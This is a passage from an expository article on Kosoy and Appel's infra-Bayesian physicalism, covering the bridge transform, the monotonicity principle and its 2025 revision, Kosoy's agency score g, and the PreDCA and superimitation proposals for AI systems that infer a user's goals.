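Suppose a program counts upwards until it finds a number that is both even and odd, then outputs 1. A computer could work on this until it broke down without finishing, and a computational universe might still assign the program an output of 1 or 0. That output would make no difference to anything physical, so in the theory's sense the world doesn't run this program. It does run many related programs that halt, such as one that reports the count after a thousand steps.

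Later notes by Kosoy extend this to learning. Suppose a hypothesis is about the output of a program that never halts. If the hypothesis includes a deadline by which a computer will return the answer, it is false and the agent can refute it. If it includes no deadline, the theory does not require the agent to learn whether it is true. Kosoy has also proposed a way to allow infinitely many programs, though each still has only finitely many possible outputs.

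Unlike in AIXI, silent programs cause no semimeasure loss here, because a physicalist hypothesis is not itself a program that prints the agent's observations.

### The bridge transform

The agent still has to work out which programs the physical world runs. Kosoy and Appel's answer is that the world runs a program if the physical state would be different had the program's output been different. We can express this using the set $\alpha$ of all computational universes that the physical facts leave open. With two programs that each output 0 or 1, there are several kinds of case:

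| Universes left open, $\alpha$ | What the physical facts settle |
|---|---|
| 00, 01, 10, 11 | Nothing, so the world runs neither program |
| 10, 11 | The output of the first program, which the world therefore runs |
| 10 | Both outputs, so the world runs both programs |
| 00, 11 | That the outputs are equal, but not what they are |

In the last case, it would be misleading to say simply that the world runs or does not run either program, so the theory uses the sets instead of a list of running programs.

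The bridge transform takes the joint belief $\Theta$ and returns a belief $\text{Br}(\Theta)$ about three things: the true computational universe $y$, the set $\alpha$ and the physical state $x$. A contribution $\theta$ belongs to $\text{Br}(\Theta)$ if it meets two conditions:

1. It gives positive probability only to cases in which $y$ is a member of $\alpha$. The physical facts cannot rule out the truth.
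2. Let $s$ be any rule that replaces each computational universe with some universe, possibly the same one. Apply $s$ to $y$ in every case, delete the cases in which the replacement is not in $\alpha$, and then ignore $\alpha$. The result must be a contribution that $\Theta$ already contained.

As a formula, the second condition requires that for every rule $s$, the contribution

$$\theta_s(y',x) = \sum_{\substack{y,\,\alpha\,:\; s(y)=y',\; y'\in\alpha}} \theta(y,\alpha,x)$$

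belongs to $\Theta$.

The second condition is the main restriction on $\alpha$. If the physical facts leave several outputs open, exchanging one for another should give something that the original belief allows. If an exchange produces something the belief rules out, then the physical facts depended on the output, and $\alpha$ was too large. In particular, $\alpha$ cannot contain a universe that $\Theta$ excludes for the physical state in question.

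### One program and one light

Suppose there is only one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the only physical fact is whether a light is on. The agent has no idea what the program outputs. It believes that the light is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if the output is 0.

| Light | Probability if the output is 1 | Probability if the output is 0 | Smaller of the two |
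|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Off | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

The program does not run when $\alpha$ contains both outputs. We first bound the probability that it does not run and the light is on. If we replace every output with 0, all these cases remain, since $\alpha$ contains 0. The second condition then requires their total probability to be at most 0.2, the chance that the light is on when the output is 0. Replacing every output with 1 gives only a looser bound of 0.9. By the same argument, the probability that the program does not run and the light is off is at most 0.1. The probability that the program does not run is therefore at most 0.3.

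The remaining 0.7 is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Kosoy and Appel prove that for one program with two possible outputs, if the agent knows nothing about which output the program gives, the highest probability that the program is not run is one minus this distance. If the light were on exactly when the output was 1, the distance would be 1 and the program would certainly be run. If the light did not depend on the output, the distance would be 0, so the probability that the program is not run could be as high as 1.

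A simple device shows where the 0.3 comes from. With probability 0.7, it runs the program and switches the light on only if the output is 1. With probability 0.3, it ignores the program and switches the light on with probability 2/3. The light is therefore on with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9 if the output is 1, and 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 if the output is 0, as required.

But the same numbers also fit a device that always runs the program, sends the output down a wire, and has a faulty switch that sometimes shows the wrong result. An agent that knows only about the light can't tell these devices apart. If its hypothesis also described the wire, it might be certain that the program runs. The transform therefore gives only an upper limit on the chance that a program doesn't run.

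### Why ordinary probabilities are not enough

The calculation works only because the hypothesis leaves the program's output open. Suppose instead that the agent uses a single probability distribution, in which the output is 1 with probability 0.5 and the light is on with probability 0.5 regardless of the output. Since the light doesn't depend on the program's output, the transform should allow for the possibility that the program isn't run.

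Infra-Bayesian physicalism doesn't find an agent if the contribution accounts for all the probability. Replacing every output with 1 leaves the cases whose output was already 1 unchanged, with probability 0.5. Any unrun case with output 0 would raise the total above 0.5, which the hypothesis forbids, so there can be none. Replacing every output with 0 likewise rules out unrun cases with output 1. The transform therefore implies that the world runs a program that affects nothing.

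Kosoy describes this as a degenerate result in which more or less every program is always running. A simpler example is an agent certain that 2 + 2 is 4. It has ruled out every other answer, so it has no case in which to check whether a different answer would change the world, and the transform counts the addition as running everywhere. An agent that really has no idea about the output allows the probability of a 1 to be anything from 0 to 1, so the replacements always stay within its belief.

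The same applies to the agent's own actions. An agent certain that it will go left considers no possibilities in which it goes right. If it evaluates going right by deleting every possibility in which it doesn't, nothing remains, so the expected loss is zero. Going right would then look perfect, like the infinite reward of Nirvana in the treatment of Newcomb's problem. To compare its actions sensibly, a physicalist agent therefore has to start without assigning them probabilities.

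### Looking for one's own program

The agent is a program, $G$, which takes a history and returns an action. It can obtain its own source code by the standard method that reflective agents also use. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, it considers two actions $G$ might return when the input is a red room, such as raising its left hand or raising its right. If the physical world would look different in these two cases, the world runs $G$ on that input, so the agent exists there and sees a red room.

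Infra-Bayesian physicalism doesn't need a bridge rule to specify where the agent is. The same hypothesis serves every agent in the world, and each finds itself by looking for a different program. A hypothesis about the towel can still include an exception for black pixels, but it now has to describe the exception in physical terms. Kosoy and Appel estimate that the simplest way to do this adds roughly the length of the agent's source code to the hypothesis. Simulators in another universe also lose most of their advantage, because bridge rules no longer add to the length of the true hypothesis. They say that such attacks remain possible but that a false hypothesis should no longer be overwhelmingly more probable than the truth.

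A physicalist agent can also learn from its own existence. If a hypothesis describes a world that never runs $G$, the agent's policy makes no difference in that world, so the hypothesis does not affect its choice. Theories that make the agent's existence likely, such as a correct theory of evolution, have more influence. Hypotheses in which the world runs $G$ on every possible input also usually have little influence, because every outcome happens whatever the agent does.

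The number of identical copies of an agent doesn't matter. Filan asks whether an agent should favour a world with ten copies of itself over a world with one, and Kosoy replies that there is no such thing as the number of copies. Two servers in different rooms may look like two copies of an AI system, but the count becomes unclear if the servers stand side by side, or if one computer does each calculation twice to catch errors. The theory depends only on whether the world runs $G$ on a given history. It does distinguish copies that see different things, such as one in a red room and one in a green room.

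### Comparing policies

The agent's losses depend on what programs output ($y$) and which of them the world runs ($\alpha$), not directly on the physical state. One reason is that each hypothesis has its own set of physical states. One hypothesis may describe atoms and another quantum fields, but both are about the same programs, so the agent can average its losses across them.

As a result, the agent cares only about computations. An agent that wants diamonds has to choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" is defined, and value the computations that simulate diamonds in that theory. To this agent, a perfect simulation of a diamond is as good as a diamond. Kosoy accepts this and welcomes it as a way to avoid puzzles about whether we live in a simulation. Anyone who thinks a simulated diamond is not a real one will see it as a serious drawback.

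To evaluate a policy $\pi$, the agent keeps only the set $C_\pi$ of cases in which $G$ behaves as $\pi$ prescribes. The loss of the policy is the worst expected loss over what remains:

$$L(\pi) = \max_{\theta \in \text{Br}(\Theta)}\ \sum_{(y,\alpha)\in C_\pi} \theta(y,\alpha)\,L(y,\alpha)$$

Here $\theta(y,\alpha)$ is the total over all physical states. With several hypotheses, the agent averages their results using their prior weights.

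Suppose an agent in a red room can press a button that opens the way to a green room with probability 0.8. Its loss is 0 if the world runs $G$ on "green room" and 1 otherwise. To evaluate pressing, the agent considers only the cases in which $G$ presses the button in the red room. With probability 0.8 the world then also depends on what $G$ does in the green room, so the expected loss is 0.2. If the agent doesn't press, nothing ensures that the world runs $G$ on "green room", and the loss is 1, so the agent presses the button.

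It would be natural to require $G$ to follow $\pi$ on every possible history. But someone might run $G$ on invented memories, and the agent would then have to plan for what that copy does. It could never rely on its own memories, and so could never learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore require $G$ to follow $\pi$ on a history only under these conditions:

- The world also runs $G$ on every earlier part of the history, and $G$ took the actions that the history records.
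- Whenever the history includes an answer from the agent's computer, the answer is correct.

If an agent seems to remember going left in a red room and is now in a green one, its policy governs its next action only if the world actually ran the agent in the red room and the agent went left there. Sleep or anaesthesia doesn't break this condition, because the history resumes where it stopped. A copy with false memories is still part of the world, but the agent treats the copy's behaviour as outside its control.

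Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative, but they show that the physicalist theory agrees with the Cartesian one, as it should, when an ordinary Cartesian agent faces an environment that does not run extra simulations of it. In that case, translating the Cartesian hypothesis into a physicalist one leaves the loss of every policy unchanged. The two theories can disagree in problems like Newcomb's, because a predictor that simulates a selfish agent gives that agent additional experiences, which the physicalist theory counts.

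### More computation is never worse

The 2021 version describes as odd its own consequence that an agent can be certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't. Suppose the agent believes that a physical state may leave open a large set $\alpha$ of computational universes. If we shrink $\alpha$ without removing the true universe, both conditions of the bridge transform still hold, because a smaller set only leads to more deletions in the second. So whenever the transform allows the world not to run a program, it also allows the world to run it.

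Suppose the agent has a loss of 1 if the world runs some program, such as a simulation of a person in pain, and 0 if it does not. The agent plans for the worst case, which always includes the program, so every policy has a loss of 1 and the preference has no effect on what the agent does. The only preferences that can affect its choices are those under which running more computations is never worse. Kosoy and Appel call this restriction the monotonicity principle.

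If an agent cares only about seeing a red room and a green room, its loss must be highest when it sees neither and lowest when the world runs it in both. It may prefer one room to the other, but it cannot prefer seeing neither to seeing the red room. For selfish agents in general, Kosoy and Appel suggest the loss

$$L(y,\alpha) = \min_{h}\ \max_{d}\ L(d)$$

where $h$ ranges over the histories that some copy of the agent really experiences, and $d$ over the full-length histories that begin with $h$. If one copy has a life with loss 0.1 and another a life with loss 0.9, the agent's loss is 0.1, so the miserable copy doesn't count. If a copy's history ends early, the maximum assigns it the worst possible continuation. Wyeth and Hutter's worst-case rule for AIXI treats a sequence that stops in the same way. In the physicalist theory, it makes death the worst outcome for a selfish agent and extra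 copies never harmful. For an agent that cares about the whole world, the total destruction of everything it values is the worst outcome, and adding a separate world full of misery can never make things worse.

Most people disagree, since they can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel offer four responses, roughly in order of how plausible they find them:

1. Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists. Evolution had no reason to make us so, and it took people centuries to stop thinking of the human mind as metaphysically special.
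2. Something is wrong with the formalism.
3. No agent can be certain what follows death. Someone who prefers death to a terrible life may be giving some probability to an afterlife.
4. We should accept the principle, odd consequences included.

The third response is hard to believe as an account of what people mean. Someone who hopes that no world of pure torment exists isn't expressing an opinion about the afterlife. The first response explains why human preferences might break the rule, but gives no reason to think the rule is right.

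Kosoy and Appel also argue that the damage might be limited in practice. An AI system that obeyed the principle and had learned a user's preferences would usually choose well. It would go wrong when choosing between the end of everything and something even worse, but by then something else must already have gone badly wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and some terrible, though it would rarely have a reason to. The one exception they mention is a system that has to compromise between Alice and Bob. It might build each of them a world, and Alice's could contain things that Bob considers atrocities.

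A more principled reason for the rule is that a description of the world in terms of tennis balls may omit computations that a description in terms of atoms would include, and an even finer description might include more. Kosoy tells Filan that, for all a physicalist agent knows, something below the level of quantum fields encodes large numbers of suffering people. This supports caution about declaring that a program is not running anywhere, but it is weaker support for ignoring the difference between a world that obviously contains suffering and one that shows no sign of it.

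### The non-monotonic version

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, published in April 2025, removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. The new "conservative" transform starts from the old one and proceeds in three steps:

1. Keep only the contributions that are maximal, meaning that no probability can be added or moved to a larger $\alpha$. These are the ones in which the world runs as little as the hypothesis permits.
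2. Add everything that one can get from these by replacing computational universes, deleting the cases in which the replacement is not in $\alpha$.
3. Add all mixtures and limits of the results, and every smaller contribution.

Roughly, under the new transform, a program doesn't run unless something in the hypothesis requires the world to run it. Suppose the agent can throw a switch that connects a program to a light. With the switch off, the light doesn't depend on the program. The old transform leaves open whether the program runs anyway, while the new one implies that it doesn't. An agent that doesn't want the program to run can therefore keep the switch off and have a loss of 0. The new transform also lets a selfish agent with several copies care about all of them, instead of only the most fortunate one.

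The second step preserves a rule that the 2025 version treats as fundamental. A hypothesis may not favour one output over another when the physical facts leave both open, so an agent cannot be certain that 7 × 9 is 63 in a world where nothing ever depends on the product. It may still have partial information about a program that the world does not fully run. For example, it could conclude that a simulated person would suffer even if it has not worked out exactly how that person would react. The agent can then object to running the full simulation, which gives it a reason to stop at the rough conclusion. The post warns that too much reluctance to run computations might prevent the agent from learning.

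The drawback is that new information no longer simply narrows down what the agent considers possible. Suppose a program can output either 1 or 2, and the world has only one possible physical state. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program does not run, since nothing can depend on it. Now suppose the agent's hypothesis includes the fact that the output is 1. The set $\alpha$ can contain only universes that the hypothesis allows, so it contains only the one where the output is 1. The agent then becomes certain that the program runs, which it had ruled out before it had this information. Under the old transform, the agent would first have been undecided and then certain, as one would expect.

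Kosoy and Appel had already considered a repair of this kind in 2021 as an easy way to escape monotonicity. They set it aside because it loses this property, and they expected the loss to interfere with learning. One of their arguments makes the loss look less serious. An agent is part of the physical world, so once it learns the output of a program, its memory records that output and something physical depends on it. But the example has only one physical state, which leaves no room for a memory, so the argument at most suggests that realistic hypotheses would avoid the problem.

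Kosoy thinks some of the old asymmetry will survive in any theory of how physicalist agents learn. An agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one is not, whatever the transform implies about a given hypothesis. The change also affects an earlier application to quantum mechanics. In that work, the probabilities of each measurable quantity follow the usual quantum rule, the hypothesis leaves the correlations between quantities open, and the worst case is the one in which the world runs as few computations as possible. Several proofs in that work rely on monotonicity, so the change would require new ones.

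Both versions lack a theory of learning. The 2021 work proves no regret bounds, and the 2025 post calls this the biggest gap in the theory. Kosoy sketches one simple guarantee, that an agent should do as well as if it had known from the start which world it is in, provided it can find out by a harmless experiment.

No one knows how much computation the bridge transform needs in general. A hundred programs with two possible outputs each give $2^{100}$ computational universes, and the transform considers sets of them. Emmy can now appear in her own hypotheses without bridge rules, but she would need a way to find herself there that takes much less computation.

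## When does infra-Bayesian theory count a program as an agent?

The bridge transform identifies which programs the physical world runs, but most of these programs are not agents. A world that contains Emmy also contains pocket calculators and lift controllers, and the transform treats their programs the same way as hers. To distinguish agents from other programs, Kosoy uses a score, $g$, which measures how unlikely a random policy is to do as well as the program. This score was designed to address problems with an older one.

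### An average over every computable world

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns this idea into a number:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

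Here $E$ contains every computable environment whose total reward is bounded, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. AIXI ranks highest on this scale, which is uncomputable because $K$ is.

Which policy ranks higher can depend on the universal machine that runs the programs. Suppose there were only two environments. In the first, going left is always rewarded, and in the second, the rewarded side alternates. A fixed policy that always goes left gets a reward of 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. A policy that learns the rule gets 0.9 in both. If the first environment takes 5 bits to describe and the second takes 8, their weights are 1/32 and 1/256. The fixed policy then scores 1/32 + 0.5/256 = 0.033, and the learning policy scores 0.9 × (1/32 + 1/256) = 0.032. On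 a machine that swaps the two lengths, the fixed policy's score drops to 0.020, while the learning policy still scores 0.032.

Including all computable environments does not help. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI can score almost the minimum when measured with a universal prior other than its own. Any computable policy, even "always go left", also scores almost the maximum under some universal prior. Such a prior can give most of its weight to worlds where departing from that policy ends all reward.

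*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) adds that the measure fixes the goal in advance, because the reward is one of the agent's observations. A chess program that aims only to win, regardless of this reward, may get a low score however well it plays.

### How rarely a random policy does as well

Kosoy's $g$ compares a policy with other policies instead of adding up its rewards. In the Cartesian version, fix a utility function $U$, a prior $\zeta$ over environments and a baseline $\xi$, which is a distribution over policies. For this goal and prior, the score is

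$$g(\pi) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi'\sim\xi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi'}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U]\Big]$$

Suppose a robot turns left or right at each of ten junctions on its way to a charger. Each list of ten turns is a policy, and the baseline gives all 1,024 policies equal probability. At eight junctions a wrong turn leads to a detour, and at the other two either turn is fine. If the robot gets all eight right, 4 policies do at least as well as its own, counting its own. The chance of drawing one of them from the baseline is 4/1,024, or 1/256, so $g$ is 8 bits, one for each junction where the turn matters.

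| Wrong turns among the eight | Policies that do at least as well | $g$ in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 36 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 148 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 652 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 0 |

If $g$ is 8 bits, it takes 256 random draws on average to find a policy as good as the robot's. Only the ranking of the policies matters, so doubling every utility doesn't change $g$. A robot that takes every wrong turn gets a $g$ of 0, whereas maximum entropy goal-directedness gives the highest score to a mouse that always flees the cheese. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a similar measure of optimisation power that counts outcomes instead of policies.

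### Scoring a program instead of a policy

In the physicalist theory, one scores a program $G$ that may run anywhere in the world. Kosoy and Appel define its "physicalist intelligence" as

$$g(G \mid \xi;\zeta,L) := -\log \Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\Big[L_{\text{pol}}(\ulcorner G\urcorner,\pi,\zeta) \le L_{\text{pol}}(\ulcorner G\urcorner,G^*,\zeta)\Big]$$

$G^*$ is the policy that $G$ actually follows, and $L_{\text{pol}}$ is the worst-case loss of a policy, averaged over hypotheses. The inequality points the other way because a lower loss is better. The formula has four inputs:

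- The source code $\ulcorner G\urcorner$ works as an address. It identifies the places where the world runs $G$, and the calculation then supposes that $G$ had followed $\pi$ there.
- The baseline mixture $\xi$ is again a distribution over policies.
- The prior $\zeta$ gives weights to physicalist hypotheses.
- The loss function $L$ specifies the goal. It may refer to $G$, as in "maximise my own happiness", or not, as in "maximise Alice's happiness".

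If the world runs the robot's program only at the ten junctions, the count is unchanged and $g$ is 8 bits. Now suppose a guard simulates the robot's whole journey in advance and locks the charger away if the simulated robot turns left at the tenth junction, one of the two where the direction made no difference. If $G$ had followed another policy, the simulated robot would have followed it too. If the robot turns right at the tenth junction, only 2 policies do as well as its own, and $g$ rises to 9 bits. A Cartesian hypothesis that treats the lock as fixed in advance would leave out the policy's effect on the lock.

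If the world never runs a program, every random policy does as well as the program's own, so $g$ is 0. An agent can have a score without knowing its own source code, because only whoever calculates the score needs the code. This matters if the theory is to apply to human beings.

### From a score to a test for agency

One can always invent a goal that a given program serves perfectly (the triviality problem again), so a high $g$ for some goal does not show that the program is an agent. Kosoy addresses this by subtracting the goal's complexity, $K(U)$. A program counts as an agent to the extent that $g(G \mid U) - K(U)$ is large for some utility function $U$.

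The same difference indicates what the program wants. In Kosoy's proposal, the probability that $G$ has the utility function $U$ is

$$\Pr[U] \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[U(\ulcorner G\urcorner,\pi) \ge U(\ulcorner G\urcorner,G^*)\big]}$$

The right-hand side equals $2^{\,g-K(U)}$, so each extra bit of $g$ doubles a goal's probability and each extra bit of complexity halves it. Suppose the robot that made no mistakes turned left five times in ten, and an observer considers only three goals.

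| Possible goal | $K(U)$ | $g$ | $g-K(U)$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the charger with no detours | 5 | 8 | 3 | 0.85 |
| Take exactly these ten turns | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Turn left as often as possible | 2 | 0.7 | −1.3 | 0.04 |

The second goal fits the robot's behaviour perfectly, but describing it takes as many bits as the fit gains, because the turns follow no simple pattern.

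Suppose instead that someone has wired the robot to turn left every time. The goal "always turn left" takes 2 bits to describe, and only one of the 1,024 policies fully achieves it. The robot would score 10 − 2 = 8, which would make it more of an agent than the robot that found its charger. A commenter on an account of Kosoy's proposal raised the same problem for people. With a uniform baseline and enough actions, the theory might imply that a person's only goal is to act exactly as that person's brain would.

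To fix this, Kosoy and Appel suggest changing the baseline $\xi$ to a simplicity prior, which gives simple policies more weight. If "always turn left" then has a probability of 1/4, $g$ cannot be above 2 for any goal, so subtracting 2 bits for this goal leaves at most 0. Doing nothing is also a simple policy, so a stone scores low.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives a Cartesian version that no longer takes the goal and the prior as given:

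$$g(\pi) := \sup_{U,M}\Big(\min_{\pi'\,:\;\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]} K(\pi') \;-\; K(U,M)\Big)$$

Here $M$ is a universal machine and $\zeta_M$ the Solomonoff prior that it defines. The formula uses the goal and prior that make the policy look most like an agent's, with a penalty for complicated goals and priors. It also uses the length of the shortest program that does as well as the policy, instead of the probability of drawing a policy that does as well. Roughly, the result is the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. Unlike universal intelligence, it changes by at most a constant when complexity is measured with a different machine.

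The two ways of measuring rarity can give different answers. If the shortest program that does as well has 20 bits, the shortest-program version starts from 20. If another 1,024 programs of 25 bits also do as well, their combined weight is $2^{-15}$, so the probability version starts from just under 15. Kosoy slightly prefers the shortest-program version, and does not know whether the two can differ by more than a constant.

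In either version, someone has to decide how many bits a program must score to count as an agent. The robot's 3 bits for reaching its charger mean very little, because measuring complexity on another machine could remove them. Only a score much larger than the difference that changing machines could make is good evidence of agency.

### No perfect physicalist agent

In the Cartesian theory, AIXI has an infinite $g$ because no computable policy matches its expected utility. In the physicalist theory, no program can have an infinite $g$ if the baseline is a simplicity prior. The probability in the definition is at least the weight that the baseline gives to the program's own policy, because that policy does as well as the program. A program of 1,000 bits can therefore score at most about 1,000. An uncomputable agent has no source code, so the physicalist definition does not apply to it.

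Kosoy and Appel expect that finite scores can be arbitrarily high. A program can obtain its own source code and then search by brute force for a policy whose loss is within any chosen margin of the minimum.

This ceiling can also give very capable agents a low score. A commenter pointed out that a general planning algorithm may be short. Suppose the algorithm takes 1,000 bits to describe and the goal takes another 100. The planner's policy can then be described in about 1,100 bits, so its score for that goal is at most about 1,000, however well it plans. Letting it search a billion times longer adds only a few bits to the description, which hardly raises the ceiling. The length of an interpreter sets a similar ceiling in Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices.

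Kosoy accepts this and regards the version with unlimited computation as a toy model. A more realistic version would measure complexity by computing time as well as program length. An early version by Kosoy did this by combining program length with the logarithms of the program's running time and of the time needed to prepare it, and it also counted memory. Because of the logarithms, a brute-force search through $2^n$ possibilities adds about as much complexity as writing down $n$ bits. A planner that does a lot of useful work can then score highly even if its code is short.

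### Finding the user and the user's goals

Kosoy has proposed using these tools to design an AI system that helps its user. The first version was Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, or PreDCA. The AI system, whose program is $G$, treats each of its hypotheses about the world as follows:

1. It looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing. An agent $H$ is a precursor if there is some policy such that, had $H$ followed it, the world would not run $G$. An engineer who could have cancelled the project is one example.
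2. It discards the hypothesis if some precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI system. Such a hypothesis probably describes a simulation by someone who wants to manipulate it.
3. It infers the utility functions of the human precursors and combines them.

The system then chooses a policy that serves these combined goals across the remaining hypotheses.

The first step fails if a hypothesis makes it certain that the engineer builds the system, because no possibilities remain when we suppose that the engineer does something else. An agent that is certain of its own action has the same problem when it considers other actions. Kosoy suggests also checking vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the engineer's choice open.

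The 2023 version, Physicalist Superimitation, looks for a single user instead. (Kosoy has since renamed it Computational Superimitation.) The system might start in a room with its user, who can see everything it outputs, while its camera shows it much of what the user does. At that stage, no other agent should have such a close two-way connection with the system. The system discards any hypothesis that contains no user or more than one. It then infers the goals the user had before the system had any influence on them, so it gains nothing by changing the user's mind.

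Infinitely many programs fit what a user has done so far. The PreDCA proposal selects the one with the highest $g - K(U)$, and that program also determines what the user would do in new situations. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds an optional last step in which the possible users, one for each hypothesis, bargain over the final policy.

Kosoy calls the protocol informal, and behaviour may not determine goals well enough. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal a utility function. Kosoy disagrees because a contrived goal gains nothing once we subtract its complexity. Kosoy also conjectured that two computable utility functions are locally the same, apart from their scale and zero point, if a single policy is perfectly optimal for both.

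The conjecture is false as stated. If we give zero utility to everything that follows an action the policy never takes, the policy stays optimal, but the utility function has changed. For example, a person who never gambles might regard losing money as a nuisance or as a disaster without behaving any differently. Kosoy thinks a weaker version may be true, but the goals inferred for real people will be inexact anyway because their $g$ is finite.

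It is also unclear whether human beings are physicalist agents, since the original theory does not allow such agents to prefer that the world run fewer computations. Kosoy has sketched an alternative in which the AI system gives the user a special place in its hypotheses. Its loss can then depend directly on what the user does and observes, without this restriction. The drawback is that the system again needs bridge rules, this time for the user. It might therefore accept a simulation hypothesis that a physicalist would find improbable, but Kosoy argues that this would not create a conflict with the user, who would find the same hypothesis convincing.

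### Thinking with an outside computer

Cartesian $g$ depends only on a policy, so it seems to measure only behaviour. The physicalist version also depends on source code, though mainly to locate the agent. But behaviour has a wider meaning here than usual, because a physicalist agent can also run programs on an outside computer. Kosoy tells Filan that this arrangement, "Turing reinforcement learning", was the starting point for physicalism.

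Suppose two robots make the same ten turns. The first sends its computer a request to search a map at each junction, and the second follows a stored list of turns. Their policies still differ, because each request also counts as an action. Kosoy writes that a policy in this sense reflects the agent's "conscious thoughts".

To score such an agent, one must specify which of its actions are commands to the computer and which of its observations are answers. If any interpretation were allowed, one could treat the rustling of leaves around a stone as the results of the stone's calculations. Kosoy suggests the definition of $g$ may need a penalty for complicated interpretations. At a minimum, the world must run the calculations that the agent appears to make. Kosoy is not sure this requirement is enough, because it does not establish that the calculations cause what the agent observes.

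### Learning mathematics instead of physics

No physicalist agent can have an infinite $g$, so the theory has no equivalent of AIXI to serve as an ideal. In later notes, Kosoy proposes a different standard, based on what an agent should learn. This standard cannot require the agent to learn which physical world it is in, because trying to find out may lead it into a trap. But an agent with enough computing power can safely learn what programs output, if the calculations have no harmful side effects.

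Suppose the agent must go left or right once, and one direction is fatal. It may be able to work out, after a long calculation, that its prior gives left a 0.6 probability of being safe. Kosoy's standard requires it to learn this and go left. If right was the safe direction, the agent dies but has still met the standard.

The agent in Kosoy's definition has three parts: a Learner, a Simulator and a Controller. During a training phase, the Learner chooses calculations for the Simulator to run as thought experiments. The Learner then writes a program, which the Controller runs in the outside world. The agent's regret is how much worse its loss is than the best the Learner could have achieved. This regret must approach zero as training gets longer, for every hypothesis about computations in the agent's hypothesis class. It must also be low given that the agent exists, because otherwise an agent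 that was unlikely to exist could choose poorly and still have low regret.

The Learner needs to choose some of its tests at random, because the worst case could otherwise include programs that misbehave exactly where it does not look. But if the world runs many copies of the agent, some copy will almost certainly be unlucky. Kosoy therefore uses a forgiving measure of loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_\Xi[f \mid \mu_\tau] := \min_{\pi}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\Xi\big[f\cdot\chi_{C^{\tau}_{\mu\pi}}\big] + d_{TV}\big(\pi,\mu(\tau)\big)\Big)$$

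$\Xi$ is the belief about what programs output and which of them the world runs, $f$ is the loss, and $\mu(\tau)$ is the Learner's policy when training lasts $\tau$ steps. The factor $\chi$ keeps only the cases in which the Learner follows $\mu$ in shorter training phases and $\pi$ in this one. The last term is the total variation distance between $\pi$ and the actual policy.

Suppose random testing leads the Learner to write a bad program one time in a hundred, and the loss is 1 if any copy of the agent writes one. With a million independent copies, the ordinary loss is almost exactly 1. But if a policy that never fails has a loss of 0 and is 0.01 away from the actual policy, the forgiving loss is at most 0.01.

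The definition ignores the side effects of calculations during training, including any suffering of people the Simulator simulates. Kosoy argues that an agent could not experiment as freely as learning requires if each experiment counted against it. Kosoy also thinks the training phase is unlikely to produce a program that attacks other computers, because the agent receives no observations from outside until training ends. But calculations still produce heat, so in Soares's game with the ten prizes, an agent could meet this standard, break the code during training and find afterwards that the box had destroyed the prizes.
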